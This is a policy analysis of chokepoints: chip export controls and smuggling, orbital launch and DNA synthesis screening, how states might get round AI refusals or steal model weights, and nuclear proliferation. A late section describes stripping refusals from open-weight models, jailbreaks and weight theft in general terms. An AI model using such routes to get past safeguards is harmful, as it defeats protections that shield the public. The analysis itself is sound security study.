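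Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July. China let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

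Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington had approved ten buyers and that several large Chinese firms got about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 reportedly sat in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, withheld permission to import them in bulk. At $35,000 each, those 600,000 chips would cost $21 billion, but the $2.4 billion in Nvidia sales would cover only about 70,000. Either the count is too high or buyers hadn't yet paid for most of the chips.

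Lawful chips can also cost more than smuggled ones for the same raw speed. Before April 2025 China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. They provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so even at double that price they would cost less than half as much as the H20s. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H20, which is better at running finished models than its speed suggests. Still, the price difference helps explain why a black market thrived alongside lawful sales.

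### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a task needs, and border controls can't stop them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, a task that once took 10,000 chips would need 1,250 at the central rate, about 360 at the fastest and about 3,000 at the slowest. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

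Better algorithms help someone who wants a fixed ability much more than someone who wants to keep up with the leaders, because the leaders use them too and have more chips to run them on.

Finding better algorithms also takes chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek is known for training strong models cheaply, but its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had as many chips at the time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer's founder said he wanted the chips for larger experiments. A group with a few dozen chips can use what DeepSeek publishes, but would struggle to do the same research.

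### What smugglers cannot deliver

The newest chips appear to be no harder to smuggle than older ones. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the B200, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia was then selling, was the most sought-after chip on China's black market and widely available. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of the still newer B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The H200s that Washington licensed, by contrast, are two generations behind Nvidia's latest.

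Volume is a much bigger problem. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had, and were split among many buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks. These quantities are enough for a laboratory, but training a leading model takes thousands of matching chips, delivered on time.

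A single arrest could also cut off many buyers if a few large operations handle most of the trade, as the documented cases suggest. But smuggling grew from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, so enforcement hadn't yet reduced the total.

Buyers of smuggled chips get no service or support from Nvidia, which told AP that diversion is "a losing proposition". The lack of support matters more in larger installations, where machines fail more often.

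Large orders are also hard to hide, though attention from the manufacturer doesn't always stop a sale. One broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The order still went through, according to Epoch AI's records.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to places like China. The department could choose inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

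One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be congested, and a chip that stops replying may be broken or switched off. But if 10,000 chips stopped replying in the same week, investigators would have a good reason to visit.

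The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia gave his account some support on 30 November, when it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States must use its chip-tracking software.

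Inspections look like the weakest option. The FBI says the defendants in the Supermicro case set up fake equipment to pass audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's March 2026 version requires only "periodic" inspections, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Random inspections would be harder to prepare for.

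None of this was law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had just agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would now require American permission to service machines already in China instead of banning such servicing. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three have a good chance of becoming law.

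Even then, the March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirement. Tracking could shorten the ten months or two years that prosecutors have needed to bring a case, and buyers would probably pay more for smuggled chips if their disappearance were more likely to be noticed. Tracking would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered.

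## What does it take to build your own orbital launch or DNA synthesis capacity?

Most states that built their own orbital rockets needed a decade or more, and South Korea spent about $1.5 billion on its first fully domestic one. The best-known private newcomers each spent around $100 million. A machine that makes short pieces of DNA costs about $300,000 and fits on a laboratory bench, but a buyer who wants gene-length pieces still depends on a specialised provider. All of this costs far less than independence in advanced chips, which requires tens of billions of dollars.

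### Reaching orbit

A satellite in low orbit moves at nearly 8 kilometres a second, and its rocket has to supply about 9.4, because gravity and air resistance use up the rest. The speed a rocket can gain is

u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with full tanks and m₁ its mass with empty ones. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, m₀ / m₁ has to be about 23. Propellant then makes up 96 per cent of the rocket, and the engines, tanks, electronics and satellite have to fit into the other 4 per cent. Engineers make this easier by dividing the rocket into stages and dropping each one when it is empty, but every stage is another engine that has to light and another joint that has to separate in flight.

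| Rocket | Start | First orbit | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Naro (Russian first stage) | 2002 | January 2013 | about 500 billion won ($450 million) |
| South Korea, Nuri (all Korean) | 2010 | June 2022 | nearly 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) |
| Iran, Safir | 2004, when Iran founded its space agency | February 2009 | no reliable figure |
| North Korea, Unha | 1998, first attempt | December 2012 | about $850 million for one 2012 attempt, by a South Korean estimate |
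| Brazil, VLS-1 | about 1980 | never; abandoned in 2016 | no reliable figure |
| SpaceX, Falcon 1 | 2002 | September 2008 | about $90 million |
| Rocket Lab, Electron | 2014, when the firm announced it | January 2018 | $148 million raised by March 2017 |

None of these programmes reached orbit on its first attempt. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and Elon Musk has said a fourth failure would have ended the company.

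The five-year figure for Iran is misleading because its rocket grew out of a ballistic missile, itself based on a North Korean design, so the programme really dates back to the 1980s. North Korea also started from missiles. The estimate of its spending, which reportedly includes the launch site, comes from South Korean officials, who had a reason to make the launch look wasteful. A dollar figure is also hard to interpret for a country where the state sets engineers' wages.

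South Korea bought the complete first stage of its Naro rocket from Russia, which didn't share the technology. Naro put a satellite into orbit, but South Korea still couldn't make the largest part of the rocket. It then spent another 12 years, and more than three times as much money, building its own rocket, Nuri.

Brazil shows that a large country can try for decades to build an orbital rocket and fail. A booster didn't ignite on the first flight in 1997, and the second flight failed in 1999. In August 2003, days before the planned third launch, a motor ignited on the pad and killed 21 engineers and technicians. They were among the people who knew the rocket best, and replacing them was much harder than rebuilding the pad. The official inquiry pointed to years of low budgets and too few staff.

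The low private figures are real. In a 2011 assessment, NASA reported that SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, a much larger rocket than Falcon 1. NASA's own cost model predicted that developing it the agency's usual way would have cost nearly $4 billion. But SpaceX and Rocket Lab had advantages that a refused buyer would lack. They could hire experienced engineers and order parts openly, and SpaceX flew Falcon 1 from an American military test site in the Pacific. Their first rockets, Falcon 1 and Electron, were also small, lifting a few hundred kilograms at most, while Nuri was built to lift 1.5 tonnes.

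The two firms also succeeded where others failed. Vector Launch, another American start-up, raised around $100 million and went bankrupt in 2019 without reaching orbit. If each such firm spent about $100 million and one in three succeeded (an invented rate), the average cost per success would be about $300 million.

### What missile controls and launch licences withhold

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, so governments control exports of space launchers and missiles together. The main agreement is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987 and now has 35 members. Members have agreed that they should normally refuse to export any complete rocket, including a space launcher, that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, or its main parts, such as complete stages. They should never export the factories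 that make these. They review exports of a longer list of materials, instruments and components case by case.

The regime is voluntary, and each member decides on its own exports. Members can also change their policies, as the United States did in January 2025 when it made such exports easier for trusted partners.

India had been launching small satellites since 1980, but it still took 20 years to develop an engine for one rocket stage after being refused the technology. In 1991 it arranged to buy Russian engines that burn very cold liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected and imposed sanctions in 1992, and Russia then agreed to sell finished engines but not the technology. India began its own engine project in 1994 and first flew the engine successfully in January 2014. It may have worked less urgently because it could fly the Russian engines in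 the meantime.

The controls' effect on Brazil is less clear. The United States restricted rocket exports to Brazil for years, until it joined the regime in 1995. But North Korea reached orbit despite much stricter sanctions and a far smaller economy. The controls probably made Brazil's programme slower and more expensive, but the lack of money and staff hurt it at least as much.

Launch licences restrain private companies, whereas a state that launches its own rocket in effect gives itself permission. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what their citizens do in space, so an American company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration even if it launches from abroad.

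Most people who want something in orbit buy a launch instead of building a rocket. A whole Falcon 9 flight costs roughly $70 million. A refused customer cannot easily get a launch on a black market, as chip buyers can get chips, because the launch company keeps the rocket until liftoff and has to know what it is carrying. But a customer can still mislead a launch company or a regulator about its permissions. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies flew four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused to approve them. Swarm paid $900,000 after the regulators found out. The sum was small for a company with investors, but the satellites were harmless and Swarm wanted to stay in business.

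### Why launches are hard to hide

A launch site needs a pad, a tower, propellant tanks and roads wide enough for rocket stages, and engine tests leave scorch marks. These can be visible in satellite pictures, which outside analysts used to publicly identify North Korea's western launch site in 2008, more than three years before its first launch.

A country can't hide a launch from others that have early-warning satellites. American ones detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within moments of ignition, anywhere in the world. Ground radars track the satellite once it is in orbit. Other countries can also sometimes collect the spent stages that fall back to Earth. After North Korea's December 2012 launch, the South Korean navy recovered part of the first stage from the sea, and investigators found that North Korea had made most of the main parts itself.

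Failures are visible too. When an Iranian rocket exploded on its pad in August 2019, commercial satellites photographed the damage before Iran acknowledged the accident. Every programme in the table failed at least once before its first success, so visible failures can give other countries early warning. North Korea's rivals had 14 years' notice between its first attempt and its first satellite.

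### How screening works as a chokepoint

A machine builds synthetic DNA from a sequence typed into a computer, without copying it from a living thing. Laboratories order it online from specialised companies for ordinary work such as developing vaccines and studying cancer. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, the scientists who first built a virus's genome from synthetic DNA in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000.

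A provider that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is who he claims to be. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if a sequence raises a concern, the provider looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Each order therefore gives the provider information that the seller of a pipette never gets. IFP and its research partners looked at more than 200 other points in biological supply chains where governments might intervene, and found none as promising.

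The DNA synthesis chokepoint differs from those for chips and rockets because nobody wants to withhold synthetic DNA in general. Providers want to sell to nearly everyone and refuse only a tiny share of orders. Screening is a lot like a closed AI model's filters, and it can fail in the same two ways, by letting a dangerous request through or by annoying innocent customers until they go elsewhere.

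Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, which free software can do. In a study that IFP cites, a human review costs $14.04 per customer, and an AI-assisted review costs $1.18. Even $14 is small next to a large order, but a provider that skips the check saves the money and may win customers who are in a hurry. No known bioweapon has used synthetic DNA, so providers see little benefit to themselves from screening.

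### How much of the market screens?

In 2023, centralised providers who screen customers and orders seemed to produce nearly all synthetic DNA, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023), a non-profit in Washington. The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, have long claimed to have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

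The consortium's share looks very different when measured by number of companies. *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a presentation from the provider Twist Bioscience (Diggans, 2025), reports that the consortium had 40 members from 10 countries. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. Even if all 40 members were among them, the consortium would include only about a fifth. Some companies outside it also screen, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count of them.

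Both answers can be right, because the largest companies are members. Capacity better measures how much DNA gets checked, but the number of companies matters more for security, because a buyer refused by one provider can try another, just as a person refused by one AI model can try a less careful one. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage, and reports that studies have found the industry's screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

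IFP nevertheless argues that if one provider is careless, the others' screening is still useful. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars in the cities that adopted it had one, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell which providers screen risks an investigation with every order.

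If 80 per cent of DNA synthesis providers screen orders and each catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones, a dangerous order sent to a random provider has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. If only 20 per cent screen, the chance falls to 18 per cent. In IFP's more detailed model, which also includes deterrence and repeated attempts, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but security improves rapidly above 50 to 60 per cent. IFP's goal is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030.

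The comparison with car theft is probably too optimistic. A car thief steals for a living and has to avoid being caught to keep doing it, but someone planning a single attack needs to succeed only once and may care much less about being caught afterwards. Deterrence also fails if nobody follows up on refused orders, because a provider that quietly turns a buyer away protects itself but leaves the buyer free to continue.

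About 25 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 per cent are in China and 11 per cent are in the European Union. Laws that covered every American and European company would therefore reach 36 per cent, well below the level at which benefits become large in IFP's model. Adding China would bring this to 69 per cent. Some companies elsewhere screen voluntarily, so actual coverage would be higher, but the plan seems unlikely to work without Chinese companies. Leading Chinese companies already take part in the consortium.

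### The law in late 2026

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Companies and other private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The health department later issued guidance for providers, customers and the makers of benchtop machines (summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*), and the White House added a framework in 2024.

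On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that NIST has verified,
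- verify its customers,
- report flagged orders, and
- keep records for at least eight years.

A researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Screeners must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which helps with buyers who are turned away and try again.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for certification. A future president could revise it, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts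 that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time.

The policy also conflicts somewhat with IFP's plan. Grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, but IFP warns against public lists because people trying to evade screening could use them to see which companies to avoid. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this difficulty, since buyers would have to assume that all of them screen.

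Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has its own version. Neither had passed as of mid-November, and NTI hoped for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Support for mandatory screening is unusually wide. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for it in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and large American providers have asked for legislation, partly because it would also apply to competitors who don't screen.

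The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would mostly loosen rules to help European companies, but would also add DNA screening requirements. The EU institutions had not begun full negotiations by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austrian parliamentarians were still debating the proposal on 7 October. All the parties on their committee supported its general aims, though the Austrian states objected to giving the Commission more power. There was still no EU-wide duty to screen.

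The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority, but it had no mandate in force when IFP surveyed the field in June 2026. Analysts estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would save British society £3.50 in avoided pandemic losses, a net benefit of £150 million a year. This estimate depends heavily on how likely the analysts think a man-made pandemic is, which nobody can measure.

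American rules may also change what foreign companies do. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that, even without a treaty, companies elsewhere may start screening to keep selling to American customers. IFP knows of a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But this only influences companies that want American customers.

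### A provider or a machine

Someone who didn't want to depend on these companies could start one or buy a machine.

Twist Bioscience, a leading DNA synthesis provider founded in 2013, had lost more than $1 billion in total by 2024. Much of that went on research, sales and growth, so copying its factory would cost far less. About 200 companies are in the business, so a small one must be much cheaper to start. Thirty staff at $150,000 a year each would cost $13.5 million over three years, before equipment and premises. These staffing figures are assumptions, but they suggest that a modest provider would cost tens of millions of dollars, a fraction of what even the cheapest rocket programme cost.

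A benchtop machine costs even less. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) gives a price of $292,000 for the only machine then on sale that used enzymes rather than the older chemical method. The machine made pieces of up to 120 bases. A commercial provider quoted $7,500 and 40 working days for 12,000 bases, so the machine cost about as much as 39 such orders and could not do the same job.

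Long strands are hard to make because a machine adds bases one at a time and errors accumulate. If each addition works 99.5 per cent of the time (an illustrative rate), 55 per cent of 120-base strands are complete and correct, compared with 0.7 per cent of 1,000-base strands, which are roughly the length of a gene. Large providers limit these errors with better chemistry and extensive quality control, but a benchtop machine the size of a small refrigerator has less room for them. In late 2024 IFP judged that benchtop machines were not yet a viable alternative to providers or helpful for making anything as long as a genome.

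That judgement is now two years old. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of technical advances over the past six months, screening only gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, so this conclusion is unwelcome to them, which makes it more credible. They are now also looking for ways to secure benchtop machines, and say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on that problem full-time.

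Professional forecasters whom IFP consulted in 2024 gave these estimates, with the middle half of their forecasts in the last column:

| Question about benchtop machines | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| When will one make 5,000 bases? | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| When will one make 10,000 bases? | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| What will the cheapest 5,000-base machine cost in 2030? | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
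| How many machines able to make 5,000 bases will have been sold worldwide? | 54 | 11 to 172 |

The last two rows are somewhat at odds, because 54 machines at $190,000 each would bring in only about $10 million for several companies to share after years of development. Established providers already sell close to cost and can adopt the same improvements in their own factories. Low demand may therefore delay good benchtop machines, even if engineers could build them sooner. A small market would also make oversight easier, since an inspector could plausibly keep track of 54 machines.

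The United States and the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, already control exports of DNA synthesis machines designed to make more than 1,500 bases. These controls don't apply to sales within a country, and IFP doubts that members enforce them consistently. Under the new American policy, a certified machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in 王's report that this requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones already in laboratories.

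Owning a machine doesn't make someone fully independent either. The enzyme-based machine needs proprietary chemicals, which its owner has to keep ordering. The manufacturer can stop the machine by refusing to sell them, much as ASML could hurt Chinese chipmakers by refusing to service equipment they already own.

### Rockets and DNA on the four measures

| | Orbital rocket | Small DNA provider | Benchtop machine |
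|---|---|---|---|
| Money | about $90 million to $1.5 billion | perhaps tens of millions | about $300,000, plus chemicals |
| Time | 4 to 14 years, or never | probably a few years | probably months |
| Skill | hundreds of engineers in many fields | dozens of chemists, engineers and software staff | a trained laboratory worker, for short pieces only |
| Visibility | construction, tests and launches seen from orbit | a business with staff, suppliers and customers | a sale and repeat orders for chemicals |

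Orbital launch and DNA synthesis differ more in visibility than in cost. A rich enough company could pay for a rocket, but it couldn't hide the work, and a government that objected would have years to act. A DNA machine makes no heat or noise that anyone outside the building would notice. Only the seller is well placed to know it exists, so control depends on what sellers record and whom they tell. Certified suppliers will report to American authorities, but sellers in countries without reporting rules may keep no records.

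For orbital launch and DNA synthesis, as for chip factories, succeeding a second time costs nearly as much as the first. Ten benchtop DNA synthesizers would cost about $3 million at today's price.

The price of synthetic DNA has fallen much further than the price of reaching orbit. It fell from $300,000 in 2002 to under $1,000 in 2026, a factor of at least 300, or a halving about every three years. The 2002 figure may include labour as well as materials, which would exaggerate the fall, and prices cannot keep falling at that rate indefinitely. Even so, the expense of the machines will probably not restrain DNA synthesis for as long as the size of rockets restrains orbital launch.

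## How does the gap look to a determined state?

A state with good hackers or its own AI companies can get past an AI model's refusals within months at most, and often within days. The same state can spend decades trying to get past a physical chokepoint, and may still fail. Of the ten nuclear weapons projects that states have launched since 1970, three produced a weapon, after about 17 years on average. Rival governments usually had years to respond, but did not always use that time well.

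### Getting round a refusal

The cheapest way for a government to get around AI refusals is to use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, which anyone can do. Removing them takes hours and a few hundred dollars, a negligible sum for a government.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data also does less against a state than against an individual. The main expense for an attacker was getting specialists to supply the missing material, since many of them would refuse. A government with a weapons laboratory already employs such people and can tell them to do it. (It also has less need of the model's help.)

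A state can instead train its own model and decide what it refuses. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even a newer, more expensive model costs roughly as much as one or two EUV machines. But training takes thousands of advanced chips, so a state that can't get past the chip chokepoint can't train such a model.

A government may be able to order a leading developer based in its territory to hand over a version of its model without safeguards. That depends on the country's laws and politics, not on how well the developer trained the model to refuse.

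### Stealing the weights

A state that wants the best closed model can try to steal the weights if a foreign company owns it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
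| SL1 | amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | most professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | the same agencies' top-priority operations |

Leading AI companies are broadly at SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary. Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that its protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered ways in (rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). It adds that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

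Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's reason is that it might fall behind competitors who don't match its precautions.

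At SL3, stealing a model would be fairly routine work for a leading intelligence service. RAND's definition of SL4 refers to operations that the top countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year. These countries have already paid for the staff and tools, so one more operation costs them much less than it would a newcomer.

No theft of a model's weights has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Weights have leaked in other ways, as in 2023, when someone posted online a Meta model that the company had shared only with approved researchers.

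A developer can cut off someone who is using another person's access to its models, but not someone who has copied the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several of its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

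Stopping a top-priority state operation would require SL5. *Threat Model*, a text on SL5, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state might find it cheaper to train its own model, if it had the chips. When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down the requirements, appeared only in May. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months.

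Stolen weights lose value quickly because open-weight models catch up. If that takes four to seven months, a state would have to steal a new model two or three times a year to stay level with the leaders. It may prefer to steal the methods for making good models, which would help with every later model. A second RAND report says these methods are much harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

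Stealing closed models will probably become more attractive as their safeguards improve. Anthropic expects this because stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make every other way of using a model without safeguards more expensive.

### States that can only download

Most governments have no leading AI company, few advanced chips and hacking agencies with modest abilities. They cannot train a competitive model and would probably fail to steal one, so the claim that AI refusals hardly constrain states needs to be tested against these governments.

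A determined state can download an open-weight model. The chips to run one as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $540,000, or up to twice that on the black market, which even a poor government can afford. The refusals of closed models therefore either delay such a state by four to seven months or put it to the expense of finding a jailbreak. A few months may matter a great deal in hacking, but would hardly matter in a weapons programme that takes ten years.

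Weaker states, however, depend on developers continuing to publish model weights. If every developer stopped, a capable state could still train or steal a model, but a state that can only download one would be left with its last copy while the leaders moved further ahead. Refusals would then constrain it much as a chokepoint does.

A state can also be weak in most respects but strong in hacking. RAND cites a defector's claim, now over ten years old, that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. AI may give other poor states similar abilities. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It found no malicious activity on its strongest models, so older and weaker ones were apparently enough. If AI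 helps attackers more than the companies' security staff, states that cannot steal a leading model's weights today may soon be able to.

### Seventeen attempts to build the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes provide the longest record of states facing physical chokepoints. Since the 1970s the main suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials have coordinated their export controls. Almost every country has also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check civilian facilities.

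In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans identifies 17 projects in which a government had decided to build a nuclear explosive. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later have succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans measures the length of a successful project from the leadership's decision to the first successful test, or to usable weapons if there was no test. Most of the dates in this table are his.

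| State | Start | First weapon or end | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1972 | first weapon about 1990; tests in 1998 | 18 years | no agreed figure |
| South Africa | 1974 | first device 1979 | 5 years | several hundred million rand, by its government's account |
| North Korea | 1980 | first successful test 2009 | 29 years | no agreed figure |
| Iraq | 1982 | ended in 1991 without a weapon | 9 years | about $1 billion |
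| Libya | 1970 | abandoned in 2003 without a weapon | 33 years | no agreed figure |
| Iran | 1985 | no known weapon by November 2026 | 41 years, though perhaps not continuously | no agreed figure |

Some of these dates are disputable. Hymans counts North Korea's 2006 test as a failure, and others might date Pakistan's first usable weapon earlier. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Costs are even less certain, because they depend on how much civilian nuclear spending one includes.

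The difference between early and late projects is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the starting date had no influence on which 10 of the 17 projects succeeded, the chance that all seven early ones would be among them would be about 0.6 per cent. If Iran eventually builds a weapon, making 11 successes, that chance would rise to 1.7 per cent.

A lack of money is not a good explanation either. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, claimed that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power. Iraq spent about ten times as much and never produced the material for a bomb. Hymans also finds in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that succeeded were on average considerably poorer per head when they started than the ones that failed.

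### Bad managers or missing supplies?

Hymans thinks most of the later projects failed because of how their governments ran them. Building a bomb requires thousands of scientists and engineers to solve problems carefully for years, which they do best when they control their own work. In many developing countries, a powerful leader can overrule experts, reward flattery and set impossible deadlines, and he tends to interfere more as his desire for the bomb grows.

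Iraq fits this description. Its scientists began with enthusiasm, but years of distrustful and domineering leadership wore it down. When the American bombing began in 1991, the regime forced its top nuclear workers to stay in their facilities as human shields. Yugoslavia is another example. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of Hymans's book, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never delivered one.

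China is the main exception among the poorer countries. It was isolated and in political turmoil, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help around 1960, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after it started and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise above political loyalty. A merely competent manager might not have finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched two years after the test and which sent leading scientists on the nuclear submarine project to work on farms.

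In an interview with Keck (2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*), Hymans acknowledges that export controls and inspections played a role. But he argues that they can't explain most of the slowdown, because it began well before the early 1990s and both were weak until then. The first nuclear powers also succeeded with few or no foreign suppliers.

This argument probably understates the effect of denying supplies. By Hymans's own account, Iraq's programme became dependent on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers". Export controls can have this effect even when they have many gaps, because they drive buyers away from the best firms and towards ones that will cheat them. Denial and bad management also make each other worse, because a badly run project may never manage to make a missing part that a well-run one could make itself with some delay.

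The seven early projects also included those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had far more industry than Libya or Syria. The states best able to build a bomb tended to go first, so some decline was likely regardless of the controls. The Carnegie Endowment's reviewer accepts that the cases show the value of good management but notes that Hymans is trying to establish a far more ambitious theory.

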